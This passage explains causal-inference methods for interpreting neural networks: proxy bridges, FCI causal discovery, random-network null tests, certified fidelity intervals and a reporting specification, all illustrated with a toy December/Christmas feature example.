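They wanted to estimate which features support the correct answer, and report that these estimates helped them train more robust classifiers. They argue that the instrument is reasonable because the difference isn't informative about the prediction without the original activation. This argument concerns the whole vector of changes. If the alteration changes several unlabeled features, they are all part of *Z*, and the method can't isolate the effect of any one of them without a further assumption. The improved robustness is useful, but it doesn't test that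 assumption.

### Proxies for the hidden feature

Without an instrument, researchers can sometimes use two imperfect indicators of the hidden variable, called proxies. The treatment proxy *Z* must have no link to the outcome once the hidden variable and the treatment are fixed. The outcome proxy *W* must have no link to the treatment or to *Z* once the hidden variable is fixed. *Instrumental and Proximal Causal Inference with Gaussian Processes* (Zhang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) covers both this method and instrumental variables.

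The analyst then looks for a "bridge" function *b* that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid A, Z] = \mathbb{E}[b(A, W) \mid A, Z]$$

where *A* is the treatment. Averaging $b(a, W)$ over the whole population gives the outcome to expect if everyone received treatment *a*.

Suppose half of a varied set of texts mention Christmas, and the word "tree" appears in 80% of those texts and 10% of the others, regardless of whether they mention December. With December on, the right bridge assigns about 1.29 to texts containing "tree" and −0.14 to the rest. With December off, it assigns about 0.51 and −0.06. Since "tree" appears in 45% of all texts, the bridge averages about 0.5 with December on and 0.2 with it off. The difference, 0.3, is the correct average effect of December, and calculating it requires no label for Christmas. The second proxy is needed to supply the equations that determine the four bridge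 values.

*Doubly Robust Proxy Causal Learning with Neural Mean Embeddings* (Bozkurt, Galashov and colleagues, 2026) sets out the assumptions. The proxies must be informative enough to distinguish all the relevant states of the hidden variable, so a word equally common with and without Christmas would be useless. Every hidden state that occurs in the population must also occur with each treatment, which rules out the sample of letters and recipes. The paper also presents a second kind of bridge, which uses *Z* to reweight the observed outcomes. Estimates that combine the two bridges remain valid if either one is correct.

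Nobody appears to have used proxies for unlabeled features inside a network. Readings along other directions in the same activation are natural candidates, but overlapping directions pick up some of the same features, so the readings are unlikely to be independent in the way the method requires. It is also hard to justify a proxy for a variable nobody has identified. If the analyst can separate the labeled feature from the remainder, freezing the remainder is simpler and needs no proxies.

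### Causal discovery with hidden common causes

The methods so far start with a proposed cause and effect. Causal discovery algorithms instead try to find the causal graph from data, and one of them, Fast Causal Inference (FCI), allows for hidden common causes. FCI starts by connecting every pair of variables. It removes a connection if the two variables are statistically independent given some set of other variables, then uses the pattern of independencies to orient as many of the remaining connections as it can.

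FCI produces a partial ancestral graph, which represents all the causal graphs that fit the data. A two-headed arrow indicates a hidden common cause, and a circle at the end of a connection means the data don't determine which mark belongs there. *FRITL* (2021) points out that FCI tends to leave many connections undetermined, even when there are no confounders. FCI's running time can also grow exponentially with the number of variables, according to *Comparative Benchmarking of Causal Discovery Techniques* (2017). This growth is a serious problem for a dictionary with thousands of latents.

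FCI also relies on faithfulness, the assumption that variables are statistically independent only when the structure of the causal graph makes them so. Networks easily violate this assumption because they are deterministic. If activation B is an exact function of activation A, fixing A also fixes B. B then appears independent of everything else, including the activations it directly causes, so the algorithm may delete a real connection. When features overlap, cross-talk between their readings can also look like a connection that doesn't exist.

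Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, came closest to applying this kind of method to model internals. They used a related algorithm that also allows for hidden common causes. Their variables were the tokens in one input. They calculated the correlations between tokens from the model's last attention layer, taking the covariance to be $\mathbf{A}\mathbf{A}^\top$, where $\mathbf{A}$ is the matrix of attention weights.

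They then used the graph to find a small set of words that explained a prediction. For one negative film review, their method chose "bad" and "but", while two simpler attention-based methods chose "bad" along with "pizza" or "cinema". On reviews of 60 tokens, it needed 3.5 words on average, compared with 6.4 and 13.1 for the other methods. The shorter explanations aren't evidence that the graph is right. The same group later extended the approach to models of Othello and chess in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024).

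The hidden variables in this work are unmeasured causes of the input, such as what a user wanted when choosing films. They aren't unlabeled features in an activation, so the method doesn't address how to separate features. For activations, the program already specifies the causal arrows that FCI is meant to discover.

### Random networks as a control

A claim can also be wrong because the method would have produced a similar result on a network with nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis tested many small regions of the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some regions appeared to respond by chance.

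The paper makes the same point with an untrained copy of the language model BERT. Its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews correlate with whether the reviews are positive, and a probe trained on them predicts this better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests should remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because the sentiment can be decoded from the activations, even though the network has learned nothing.

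The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis on altered networks and see how often they match the original result. If *k* out of *B* altered networks score at least as high as the original, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k + 1}{B + 1}$$

Twenty altered networks are therefore enough to reach a p-value below 0.05. An analyst can randomise every weight or just a single block, rotate the activations at random, use an earlier checkpoint from training, or shuffle the labels. For probes, the paper found that comparison with random networks removed some false discoveries and made many other effects much smaller.

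This test handles learned but unlabeled features poorly. A network with a feature for Christmas but none for December could easily outperform its random copies at predicting December on letters and recipes, because training produced the Christmas feature. A better control for this error is to patch between texts that don't differ in the labeled feature. If patching the supposed "December" feature between two texts that both lack December changes the output, something other than December caused the change.

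The paper's larger proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. A researcher specifies a set of possible explanations, a distribution of questions about the network, and a measure of error. The best explanation has the lowest average error:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ \text{explanation's answer to } q)\right]$$

IIA fits this description because it equals 1 − *L* when the questions are interchange interventions and each answer is scored as right or wrong.

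If several explanations have the same lowest error, the paper recommends reporting all of them. For example, "December causes a high output" and "Christmas causes a high output" both fit the letters and recipes perfectly. If any output above zero counts as high, adding texts that mention only one of the two gives the December explanation a positive error, while the Christmas explanation still fits. Asking fewer questions cannot rule out an explanation that already fits perfectly, and it may let others fit too.

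Some philosophers and researchers would use simplicity to choose between explanations. The paper accepts this as an assumption but notes that simplicity often leaves several candidates. For example, December and Christmas are equally simple explanations of the letters and recipes.

### Precise estimates of the chosen quantity

Random networks help show whether a result is meaningful, but the analyst also needs to know how accurately the experiment measured it. Researchers often check results as they arrive and stop when the results look convincing, which makes ordinary confidence intervals too optimistic. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Amir Asiaee replaces them with intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. The researcher must first state which inputs and interventions the measured average covers.

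The choice of intervention can change the result substantially. Asiaee simplified a small network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 neurons in one layer. When each retained neuron had a 10% chance of taking its value from another image, the best simplified version agreed with the original 99% of the time. With a 50% chance, agreement fell to about 69%. Both figures are correct, so a claim that the simplified network is faithful is meaningless unless it specifies the intervention.

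The intervals can require few tests. For the milder intervention, Asiaee needed 64 tests to establish at least 90% agreement, compared with 1,141 using a more conservative method. The first method needed fewer because it takes advantage of how little the scores vary. A researcher can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, then reweight the results so that they still estimate the original average. This roughly doubled the number of tests in the easy cases, but it was better at finding failures, so it could help find texts on which an unlabeled feature changes an effect.

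Asiaee also studied the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. Patching three heads from the clean run recovered 96.4% of the clean behavior on average, and patching 13 heads recovered 97.2%. Both circuits met a 95% threshold, and the smaller one did so after 840 tests. But this is a denoising experiment, which gives almost no credit to the heads that detect the repeated name, so the score provides little evidence about whether three heads are enough to explain the behavior.

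Asiaee states that the method accurately estimates a chosen quantity but doesn't determine whether that quantity captures the right causal structure. In the toy network, for example, even a very precise average for December would not show the range from 0 to 0.6.

### A specification for causal claims

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state their estimand, the interventions they considered, and the explanations that the evidence can't distinguish. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds uncertainty and null tests to that list. When some features are unlabeled, researchers also need to report how they treated the rest of the activation and what happens when they replace the whole activation.

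The costs below assume that each test gives a score between 0 and 1. Estimating one average to within ε with confidence 1 − δ then takes at most about

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

tests if the researcher fixes the number in advance. For an accuracy of ±0.05 at 95% confidence, this is 738.

| Item | What to state | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Estimand | The exact effect, the output measure and the population of inputs | No computing, but a narrower claim |
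| Intervention | The vector, its size and location, and how the researcher found it | Controlled pairs of texts if the claim names a feature, which someone has to write and check |
| Treatment of the remainder | Whether the experiment freezes, swaps or removes it | One subtraction to freeze it; an extra run for each swap |
| Reference effect | The effect of replacing the whole activation at the same place | Usually one extra run per pair of inputs |
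| Range over contexts | The smallest and largest effects across kinds of text and remainders, as well as the average | About 12,000 tests for ten kinds of text at ±0.05, with a correction for making ten estimates |
| Null test | Results on altered networks, and on pairs that don't differ in the labeled feature | At least 19 repeats of the analysis for p = 0.05, including any training; a few runs per matched pair |

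Measuring the range over contexts usually takes the most compute when the analysis involves no training, although intervals like Asiaee's can reduce the amount needed when scores vary little. The range also addresses hidden effect modifiers most directly, so reporting only the average to save compute would be a mistake. For a first exploratory study, a few dozen varied texts may be enough to show that an effect isn't constant.

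In the toy network, the estimand is the change in *y* from one mention of December, measured by adding $d_1$ once with the remainder frozen. This effect ranges from 0 to 0.6, while replacing a recipe's whole activation with a letter's has an effect of 1.0. The null test patches December from a recipe into a text that mentions only Christmas. With the correct readout, the output doesn't change. With the projection onto $d_1$, it falls by 0.36, which reveals the misreading. None of these steps requires a label for Christmas, and an analyst can find the effect for a new text by making the same edit there.
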